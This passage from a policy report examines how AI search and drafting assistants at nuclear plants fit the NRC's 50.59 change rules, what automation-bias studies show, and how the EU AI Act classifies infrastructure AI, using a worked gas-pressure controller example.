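| Writing | Leaves out "only with the pump isolated" | Yes, if the reader reads far enough |

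Lauderdale told The Markup that AI search is not risky, because staff can go back to their old methods if it fails to find something. That works when the search visibly fails, but a worker who receives nine relevant reports has no reason to look for a tenth that the search missed.

The companies have published little about accuracy. In September 2025 the industry still lacked standard benchmarks for these tools, and Atomic Canyon agreed to develop a set with Idaho National Laboratory, according to Nuclear News' *Blue Wave recognized with IAEA innovation award*. Austin's slides, presented to the NRC during the NIVA pilot, label every screenshot "unverified output". Neither the slides nor the launch reports by Axios and World Nuclear News give an error rate. The committee overseeing the project consists of the three industry bodies and five power companies, which have good reasons to want an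 accurate tool but are not independent examiners.

A licensee could run its own test. By the weld formula, 299 correct answers out of 299 would support a claim that fewer than 1% of answers to questions of the same kind are wrong. Finding old events and quoting pressure limits are different kinds of question, so each needs its own test.

### Why nobody had to approve them

American licensees may make many changes without prior approval. Under eCFR's *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments* (10 CFR 50.59), a licensee compares each change with its final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and shows how it stays safe. The licensee needs a licence amendment if the change would alter the technical specifications (operating limits that form part of the licence) or meet any of eight criteria. Four criteria cover more than minimal increases in the frequency or consequences of accidents,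 or in the likelihood or consequences of equipment malfunctions. The other four cover a new type of accident, a malfunction with a new result, a changed limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material, and a departure from the approved methods of analysis.

Licensees follow an industry guide that the NRC endorsed in November 2000. It has three stages:

1. **Applicability.** Does this rule cover the activity, or does a more specific one?
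2. **Screening.** Could the activity adversely affect a design function (a job that the safety analysis relies on equipment to do), the way people perform or control that function, or the analysis showing that it works? Is it a test or experiment that the safety report does not describe?
3. **Evaluation.** Does it meet any of the eight criteria?

An activity that passes the screening needs no evaluation. In comments to the NRC in 2000, the industry argued that such changes cannot meet the criteria for requiring prior approval, so evaluating and reporting them would waste resources. If a change is evaluated and passes, the licensee must keep a written justification and send the NRC a summary at least every two years. The agency may therefore never receive a report under this rule about an assistant that screens out, although Atomic Canyon briefed it voluntarily.

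The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Supplemental Guidance for Application of 10 CFR 50.59 to Digital Modifications* (2020) does not count adding software as an adverse effect by itself, but it treats most digital changes to redundant safety systems as adverse because of the risk of common cause failure.

### Where advice begins to affect a safety function

A hypothetical assistant answers questions about a standby cooling pump. The safety report assumes that the pump will start when needed and that operators will start it within ten minutes of an alarm.

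| What the assistant does | What the licensee screens | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the maintenance procedure | The search tool | Screens out, since staff use the same approved procedure |
| Summarises the procedure | The search tool | Screens out, if staff still read the procedure itself |
| Drafts a version with less frequent oil changes | The new procedure | May need evaluation, because a worn pump might not start |
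| Plans a repair while the reactor is running | The repair plan | May need evaluation, or review under maintenance rules |
| Tells operators when to start the pump in an emergency | The new way of controlling the pump | Needs evaluation and perhaps NRC approval |

The assistant in the last row could cause a problem even if all its answers were correct. For example, if operators using paper procedures start the pump in eight minutes and consulting the assistant adds three, they would exceed the ten minutes assumed in the safety report. The rule explicitly covers procedures that contain assumed operator actions and response times.

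The summary in the second row is harder to regulate. If it gives the wrong torque for a bolt and a technician relies on it, the pump may fail even though the approved procedure has not changed. The licensee's screening would have been formally correct, but it depended on the assumption that technicians read the procedure itself rather than the summary.

The same summary could also mislead whoever maintains the second standby pump. The assistant would then have created a common cause failure, even though it is not installed in either pump. If each pump independently fails to start once in 100 attempts, both fail together once in 10,000. An added 1 in 1,000 chance that wrong advice has disabled both raises that figure to about 11 in 10,000.

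The rule may become more flexible. In July 2026 the NRC proposed letting licensees use numerical risk results to show that an increase is minimal, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). To use that option for an assistant, a licensee would need to know how often staff act on its wrong advice.

### How often people follow wrong advice

In their risk tables, regulators usually rate AI that gives advice as lower risk than AI that controls equipment, because they assume a person will reject bad advice. Experiments on automation bias show that people often accept it.

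In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had 80 students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. Half of them had an automated aid that pointed out events, and the researchers told these students that the gauges were always right but the aid could be wrong. When the aid failed to mention an event, these students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students working without it. When the aid made a recommendation that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

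Trained professionals do this too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
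| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The two columns cover different X-rays, so harder images could explain part of the gap. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group made errors more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

A trial with a language model is closer to the nuclear assistants. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors six cases each, with advice from ChatGPT. One group got sound advice on every case, while the other got advice with deliberate errors on three. The first group scored 84.9% and the second 73.3%, although all the doctors had been trained in using AI critically. These scores average all six cases, so the gap on the three affected cases was probably about twice as large.

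None of these people worked at a nuclear plant, where staff routinely check each other's work. That habit should help if the second person reads the original procedure, because one who relies on the same AI summary will repeat the first person's mistake.

### Evidence that people check

"A human makes the final decision" describes who is responsible. As a safety claim, it means that people catch enough of the assistant's errors before acting on them. A licensee can measure whether they do.

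The software can record how often users open the cited document before they act. Suppose an assistant gives 100,000 answers a year and 1% are wrong. If users open the source 60% of the time and notice 90% of the errors when they do, they catch 540 of the 1,000 wrong answers and accept 460. They would still accept 400 if they noticed every error in the documents they opened, but only 190 if they instead opened the source 90% of the time. With these figures, the licensee should first find out why people skip the source. They may be short of time, or the link may open a 600-page file at the first page.

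Opening a document does not prove that anyone read it, so the licensee also needs to test staff with seeded errors, which are deliberate mistakes with known answers. Airports test security staff this way by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of harmless bags. A plant could occasionally put a wrong limit into an answer and reveal the error as soon as the user accepts the answer, before any work begins. If staff found 59 out of 59 seeded errors, the result would support a claim that they catch 95% of such errors.

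The seeded errors have to be rare, because people who expect a mistake in every tenth answer will check more carefully than usual. If one answer in 200 contains a seeded error, collecting 59 of these errors takes 11,800 answers, or about 24 days at a site that generates 500 answers a day. Results from one department might not hold for another, and a night shift during a refuelling outage is a harder test than a quiet afternoon.

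Records of overrides, where users reject an answer, are useful only alongside an independent count of errors. A low override rate could mean that the assistant is rarely wrong or that users aren't checking its answers. If specialists audit 1,000 answers and find 20 wrong, but users rejected only five answers in total, users caught at most a quarter of the errors.

### Losing the old way of working

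Lauderdale's fallback of searching the old way also depends on people remembering how. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so something else, such as a heavier workload, may explain part of the fall.

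For nuclear plants, the bigger problem may be new staff who never learn to search without the assistant. The industry wants assistants partly because experienced workers are retiring, and a new engineer who always asks NIVA may not learn to notice when its answer leaves out a relevant report. A plant could give staff a few timed searches without the assistant each year and check whether their results get worse.

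### When AI drafts the case for approval

Language models also write documents that regulators rely on. In July 2025 Idaho National Laboratory planned to use a Microsoft tool to draft safety documents, according to Axios' *Microsoft, Google and others seek to flip the nuclear-AI script* (2025). In April 2026 Nuclear News reported that the Department of Energy had completed a demonstration in which a tool from the company Everstar generated chapter 5 of an NRC licence application from preliminary material. The department called the demonstration a proof of concept. It shows that a tool can produce a chapter, but judging whether the chapter is good enough to submit requires counting its errors.

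AI can write a chapter much faster than people can check it. Suppose a chapter contains 2,000 factual statements and 20 of them are wrong. A reviewer who checks 100 statements at random has a 36% chance of finding none of the errors. An engineer who writes the chapter by hand also makes mistakes, but has to work through the design and may discover that two drawings disagree. Testers could plant such contradictions in the source material and see whether the tool reports them or hides them in smooth prose.

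Nuclearn has gone further and automated parts of the 50.59 process itself. In the presentation *Automating 50.59s with AI*, Fox, the company's chief executive, estimates that plants do about 100 applicability determinations and ten screenings for every full evaluation. He considers AI ready for the first two stages. For full evaluations, he says it is definitely useful for research but only "maybe" rigorous enough.

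That order makes sense for workload, but an error at an early stage can do more damage. If the AI wrongly screens a change out, the review ends, whereas wrongly sending one to evaluation only takes up some of the engineers' time. In 1,000 screenings at Fox's ratio, about 100 changes should go on to evaluation, and an AI that missed 5% of those would screen out five of them. A plant might even use an assistant to screen an upgrade that expands the assistant's own role, so somebody else should do that screening.

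Fox acknowledges the difficulty. His system makes more than 80 calls to language models for one applicability determination. If each call were right 99% of the time and errors were independent, all 80 would be right only 45% of the time. Other agents in the system challenge the results, so the final error rate should be lower, but Fox does not report it.

Fox's example of a model's mistake is less convincing. Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, listed four screening questions, and Fox objects that the Nuclear Energy Institute's guidance has only two. But the guidance divides the first question into three parts, and the model's questions closely match those parts plus the second question, so even an expert's judgement that an answer is wrong needs checking against the source.

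### The critics' case and the developers'

The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) argues that the AI industry's demand for electricity is undermining nuclear regulation. It reports that AI companies hope to obtain 5 to 50 gigawatts of extra nuclear power by 2028, although a large reactor supplies at most about one gigawatt and nuclear projects often take 10 to 20 years. These figures are good evidence that the timetable is unrealistic, even if reopening closed reactors can provide some of the power sooner. They also show why AI companies would press for faster approvals, but not that any particular approval was unsafe or that document assistants are unsafe.

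Later events partly support the institute's warning. When the NRC proposed its licensing changes in July 2026, its chairman said they would remove "unnecessary conservatism" to speed up reactor deployment. Whether the conservatism is unnecessary depends on the provision. For instance, letting licensees use numerical risk results could make their reviews more rigorous or more lenient, depending on how sound the numbers are.

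Lauderdale argues that the industry cannot expand without generative AI because it has too few engineers. The shortage appears to be real and is evidence that plants need help, but it does not show that the assistants are accurate. It also leaves fewer experienced people to catch errors. PG&E's figure of 15,000 hours is the time spent searching, and the company predicted a large saving but did not report one. Lauderdale also sells the product, and one of his investors, Nvidia, makes the chips that run it at Diablo Canyon.

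The NRC holds that its existing rules are generally sufficient for AI. Fierce Network's opinion piece *Unregulated nuclear AI is here* calls this contradictory because the agency has written no rules specifically for AI. The position is consistent, since 50.59 covers changes to a plant whatever technology they use. The piece is also careless with its evidence, relying on unnamed experts and counting a Purdue University reactor among its four "live" ones. The gap in the rules is narrower than the piece suggests. The rules apply when an assistant changes a procedure, but they don't cover the risk that a technician will trust an inaccurate summary of it.

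In 2025, Tamara Kneese of the research group Data & Society told The Markup that she did not trust that generative AI at Diablo Canyon would stay limited to one kind of task. The alarm-diagnosis and troubleshooting tools suggest she was right about the industry's direction. Each new use may be reasonable, but a licensee should screen each one separately instead of relying on the original search tool's screening result.

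Diablo Canyon's independent safety committee learned of the plant's language-model assistant from news reports, visited twice and had no safety concerns. But it visited in December 2024 and January 2025, when the tool searched only public documents. If the committee returns, it could ask how often staff open the plant procedures that the assistant summarises.

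## The EU AI Act: the criteria as legal duties for critical infrastructure

American nuclear rules apply when a licensee changes its plant, whatever technology it uses, whereas the European Union's AI Act regulates the AI itself. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and makes most of the usual criteria, from data quality to human oversight, legal requirements for "high-risk" systems. The main duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, has lighter duties. ONR does not apply the Act, because Britain is outside the EU, but a British supplier that sells to an EU gas company has to comply.

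The Act classifies AI systems as high-risk by two routes. The first covers safety components of products such as lifts and pressure equipment, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) addresses it. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas, including employment and biometrics. The Annex III entry on critical infrastructure covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

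### What falls inside

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) interpret this entry narrowly. The system must be a safety component, it must serve one of the listed sectors, and its user must be a "critical entity", an organisation that a national government has identified as providing an essential service. The table applies the draft and the amended Act to several kinds of AI.

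| System | Infrastructure category? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure monitoring for drinking water | Inside | Direct safety function |
| Translation tool for transport control staff | Inside | Contributes to safe public transport |
| Anomaly detector in a reactor | Outside | Nuclear law covers it |
| Controller at a chemical plant or oil refinery | Outside | Sector not listed |
| Detector of cyberattacks on a power grid | Outside | Used only for cybersecurity |
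| Camera that stops a factory robot | Outside | Machinery law will contain matching requirements |

A reactor protection system would fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category, which seems odd when a translation tool falls inside it. The nuclear exclusion comes from a recital in the EU's directive on critical entities, which leaves out the "specifically nuclear elements" of power plants because other treaties and laws cover them. AI in a nuclear plant's electrical equipment could still count as high-risk. Because the high-risk label also depends on which other laws apply, it is a poor guide to how dangerous a use is.

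### Classifying a gas-pressure controller

Suppose a supplier sells a model that reads pressure sensors across a town's gas network and adjusts the pressure at the supply stations every five minutes. Its stated purpose is to reduce leaks by keeping the pressure low. If it sets the pressure too high, gas could escape from weak joints. Setting it too low could put out flames in people's homes, and unburnt gas could flow in when the pressure returns.

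Gas distribution is a listed sector, but under the draft guidelines the software would fall within the category only if the network's operator is a critical entity. The same software could fail just as dangerously on a neighbouring network whose operator is not one. Governments had until 17 July 2026 to identify critical entities, according to IEA's *Directive 2022/2557 on the resilience of critical entities*. They started late, and most had yet to implement the directive in September 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Critical infrastructures; Commission publishes guidelines to help Member States implement 2022 directive*.

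The gas controller counts as a safety component because its failure would endanger health and safety. The supplier might argue that its model saves gas and so falls outside this category. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, partly supports this argument, since it now excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation. But AI whose failure would endanger health and safety always counts as a safety component.

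The draft guidelines, written before the final amendments, focus more on whether the AI itself performs a protective function, and they exclude systems that only optimise or inform. But they include AI that adjusts traffic lights in response to traffic, which is the closest example to the gas controller. The controller is therefore probably a safety component on either reading.

A backup could change whether the controller counts as a safety component, because the European Commission would take into account any independent system that could prevent the harm. If the network had mechanical valves that close when the pressure gets too high, the controller would still be a safety component, because the valves do nothing about low pressure and could even cause it by closing. If other equipment also dealt safely with low pressure, the supplier would have a good argument that the controller is not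 a safety component.

Japan's guidelines for chemical plants also lower the requirements when there is independent protection, but they do so in steps and always keep ordinary quality control. By contrast, a European system that leaves the high-risk category is freed from all the high-risk duties at once. The draft also sets no limit on how often the AI may need its backup, although frequent need makes an accident more likely.

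### The exemptions

A system on the Annex III list can still avoid the high-risk label if it does one of the following without materially influencing a decision:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- detects departures from past patterns of decisions, without replacing proper human review
- prepares for an assessment, for example by searching records

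The gas controller does none of these. The supplier could have an operator approve each setting, but under the Commission's draft, adding a person does not by itself change the class. Recommending a specific setting isn't a preparatory task either. The law firm briefing *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (McCann FitzGerald, 2026) predicts that the exemptions will be of little use for infrastructure, because a system that directly protects a network does more than these minor tasks. A provider that claims an exemption must document its reasons and register the system, but it does not need an authority's approval first.

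The draft's examples are less consistent about AI that gives advice. AI that detects anomalies in a power grid is covered if it supports decisions about critical functions such as shutdown, but not if it flags anomalies for an operator to check. In practice, these could be the same product. The draft also lists detecting worn parts as a possible safety function, yet the AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure*, which reproduces the draft's examples, excludes a maintenance tool for gas pipelines because separate safety systems keep working. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI general principles* (2026) state that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

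### What the provider must show

Articles 9 to 15 of the Act contain the technical requirements. The middle column gives examples of evidence for the gas controller.

| Article | Evidence that would count | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 9: risk management | A list of hazards, the measures against each, and tests of those measures | How much remaining risk is acceptable |
| 10: data governance | The origin of the data, how developers cleaned them, and which conditions are missing | How many examples are enough |
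| 11: technical documentation | A description of the design, with signed and dated test reports | How good the results must be |
| 12: logging | Automatic records of readings, settings, overrides and model versions | Exactly which events to record |
| 13: transparency | Instructions that state accuracy, limits and known hazards | How much to explain about each output |
| 14: human oversight | Trials in which operators stop the AI and restore fixed settings | How often operators must succeed |
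| 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Pressure errors, tests with failed sensors, and attempted attacks | Any minimum level of performance |

The Act's numerical requirements concern record-keeping. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years and the logs under their control for at least six months. Six months is short for a gas network. If the controller makes mistakes only in very cold weather, the operator could delete January's logs in July and have none to compare with the next winter's.

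**Risk management.** Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as "technically feasible". This looks stricter than Britain's ALARP test because it does not mention cost, but the provider then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, without anything like ONR's figures for annual risk of death. The article also requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance, which is more useful. A supplier that chose its pressure limits after seeing the results would not meet this requirement, so an assessor should check that the test plan predates the test.

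**Data governance.** The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider must look for biases that could affect health and safety or lead to discrimination. For a gas network, the likely problem is too few records of rare weather rather than unequal treatment of groups. Five years of records cover 1,826 days, of which perhaps six were colder than −10°C. A model that fails on all six and works on every other day is right on 99.7% of days, so the provider should report results for cold days separately and may need to add simulated ones.

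The amended Act also deals with a problem seen in the British sandbox, where suppliers were reluctant to share training data and performance details. A provider and its AI component suppliers must agree in writing what information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Free and open-source components are mostly exempt.

**Transparency.** Operators must be able to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. For the gas controller, the instructions might state the lowest temperature covered by the tests and what happens when a sensor fails. Article 13 does not require a faithful account of how the model reached each setting. Elsewhere the Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI, but that right does not cover infrastructure systems.

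**Human oversight.** Operators must be able to override the system and halt it in a safe state. Cutting off the gas would be unsafe, so halting the system has to mean returning to fixed pressure settings. If a wrong setting could put out flames at the far end of the network within 12 minutes, a convincing trial would show that operators notice the error and restore the fixed settings before then. The Act requires providers to help users remain aware of automation bias, but it does not require proof that users catch errors.

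**Accuracy and robustness.** Both must reach an "appropriate" level, which the provider must declare in the instructions. Suppose the supplier wants to show that dangerous pressure drops happen less than once every ten years in each district. It tests the controller in 100 districts for four months, about 33 district-years, and sees none. If such events occur at random, the result supports a rate below 3/33, or about 0.09 a year, at 95% confidence, which meets the target. But a cold spell hits all 100 districts on the same night. If cold causes the failures and the test period included only one cold spell, the supplier ran something closer to one trial than to 100. Under the Act's wording, it could still declare the 0.09 figure, so somebody has to check how the supplier calculated it.

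Security needs its own evidence, including tests by skilled attackers. Under the amendments, a product that meets the relevant requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15.

### Who checks

Providers of AI systems for critical infrastructure assess their own compliance. Article 43 requires them to follow a procedure called "internal control". The provider must confirm that its quality management system, technical documentation and development process meet the requirements, then sign a declaration of conformity, apply the CE mark and register the system with national authorities. Annex III systems need an outside assessor, called a notified body, only in some biometric cases. The European Union's amending regulation confirms this by including biometrics as the only Annex III area in its list of specialisms for notified bodies.

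The product route can lead to a different answer. If the supplier built its AI into a pressure-limiting device covered by pressure-equipment law, that law's assessment procedure would apply and might involve a notified body.

| | Gas controller under the AI Act | Nuclear safety system in Britain | Aircraft system in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who makes the case** | Provider | Licensee | Applicant for certification |
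| **Who examines it before use** | The provider itself | ONR, in proportion to the risk | EASA or a national authority |
| **What the case covers** | The AI system and its intended purpose | The system in its particular plant | The system in its particular aircraft |

National authorities can demand the gas supplier's documents, investigate and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. They normally do so after the system is on the market, which is reasonable when faults show up quickly and do little harm. But the gas controller's worst fault might not show up until the coldest night in ten years.

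The bottom row of the table also matters because a provider can test its controller thoroughly without knowing that one customer's gas network has an old main that cannot tolerate a sudden rise in pressure. The gas company has to follow the instructions and monitor the system, but the AI Act does not require it to write a safety case for its own network. National gas safety law may require something similar.

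Aviation authorities still certify AI safety components through their own approval process, but EU aviation rules on those components must take the Act's technical requirements into account.

### What standards would add

Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. They are voluntary, but once the EU's Official Journal lists one, a provider that follows it gains a "presumption of conformity". Authorities must then assume that the provider meets the duties the standard covers, unless they have evidence that it does not.

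In 2023 the Commission requested standards on ten topics, including data quality, logging, human oversight and robustness. The first draft to reach public consultation was prEN 18286, on quality management, in October 2025. In July 2026 the amending regulation still described the standards as delayed. ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, can help a company organise its work but gives no presumption of conformity.

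A quality management standard describes how a company should run its development process, and does little to specify how closely a controller must hold the gas pressure. The accuracy and robustness standards could help more by prescribing how to measure errors and report uncertainty. But one standard for every high-risk use, from exam marking to gas pressure control, can hardly set a single pass mark. Weld inspectors can aim for 90% detection at 95% confidence because their industry agreed on that figure for a narrow task. The gas industry would probably have to agree on its own figure.

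### The dates now in force

The European Commission proposed the amendments in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* on 19 November 2025. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for infrastructure would have applied.

| High-risk system | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, including infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
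| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late again.

High-risk systems that reach the market before the duties apply to them are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers every copy of the same type and model, not just those already sold. If the gas supplier lawfully installs one controller in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design for years without meeting the high-risk duties. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

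### Was the delay justified?

The case for delay is mostly practical. The EU says that standards, national authorities and conformity assessment arrangements were late, which made compliance more expensive than expected. A supplier that designed its tests in 2026 might have had to repeat them a year later because a new standard measured errors differently. Small companies would find this hardest to afford. The amendments also let more of them meet parts of the quality management duty in a simplified way, which only microenterprises could do before.

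Some critics think the simplification did not go far enough. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the changes are largely cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time. Haynes, in the ALFIE research project's *EU AI Act implementation*, presents the amendments as part of a debate about how to balance innovation and competitiveness against public protection.

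The opposite objection is that the delay leaves hazardous uses uncovered. A gas controller installed in 2026 can cause the same accident as one installed in 2028, and a provider does not need a European standard to list hazards, keep logs or test the system with a broken sensor. Late standards are a good reason to postpone penalties for using the wrong metric, but a weaker reason to postpone these basic duties.

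"Uncovered" is too strong a word for nuclear plants and aircraft, whose safety systems other regulators examine before use, or for gas networks, which remain subject to their own safety laws. The objection is most convincing where no authority examines the AI before use. In those cases, the exemption for existing designs may do more harm than the 16-month delay, because the exemption has no end date for private operators. It could also discourage repairs. If retraining a model to handle cold weather counts as a significant design change, the supplier would have to meet all the high-risk duties, so it may prefer to leave the fault unfixed.

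A gas company can demand compliance with the high-risk requirements in its purchasing contracts without waiting for the law to require it. The European Commission notes that operators can do this whether or not they are critical entities. The contract could require results for cold days and thresholds set before testing, and include a right to inspect the raw data. It could also oblige the supplier to fix serious faults even if doing so ends its exemption.
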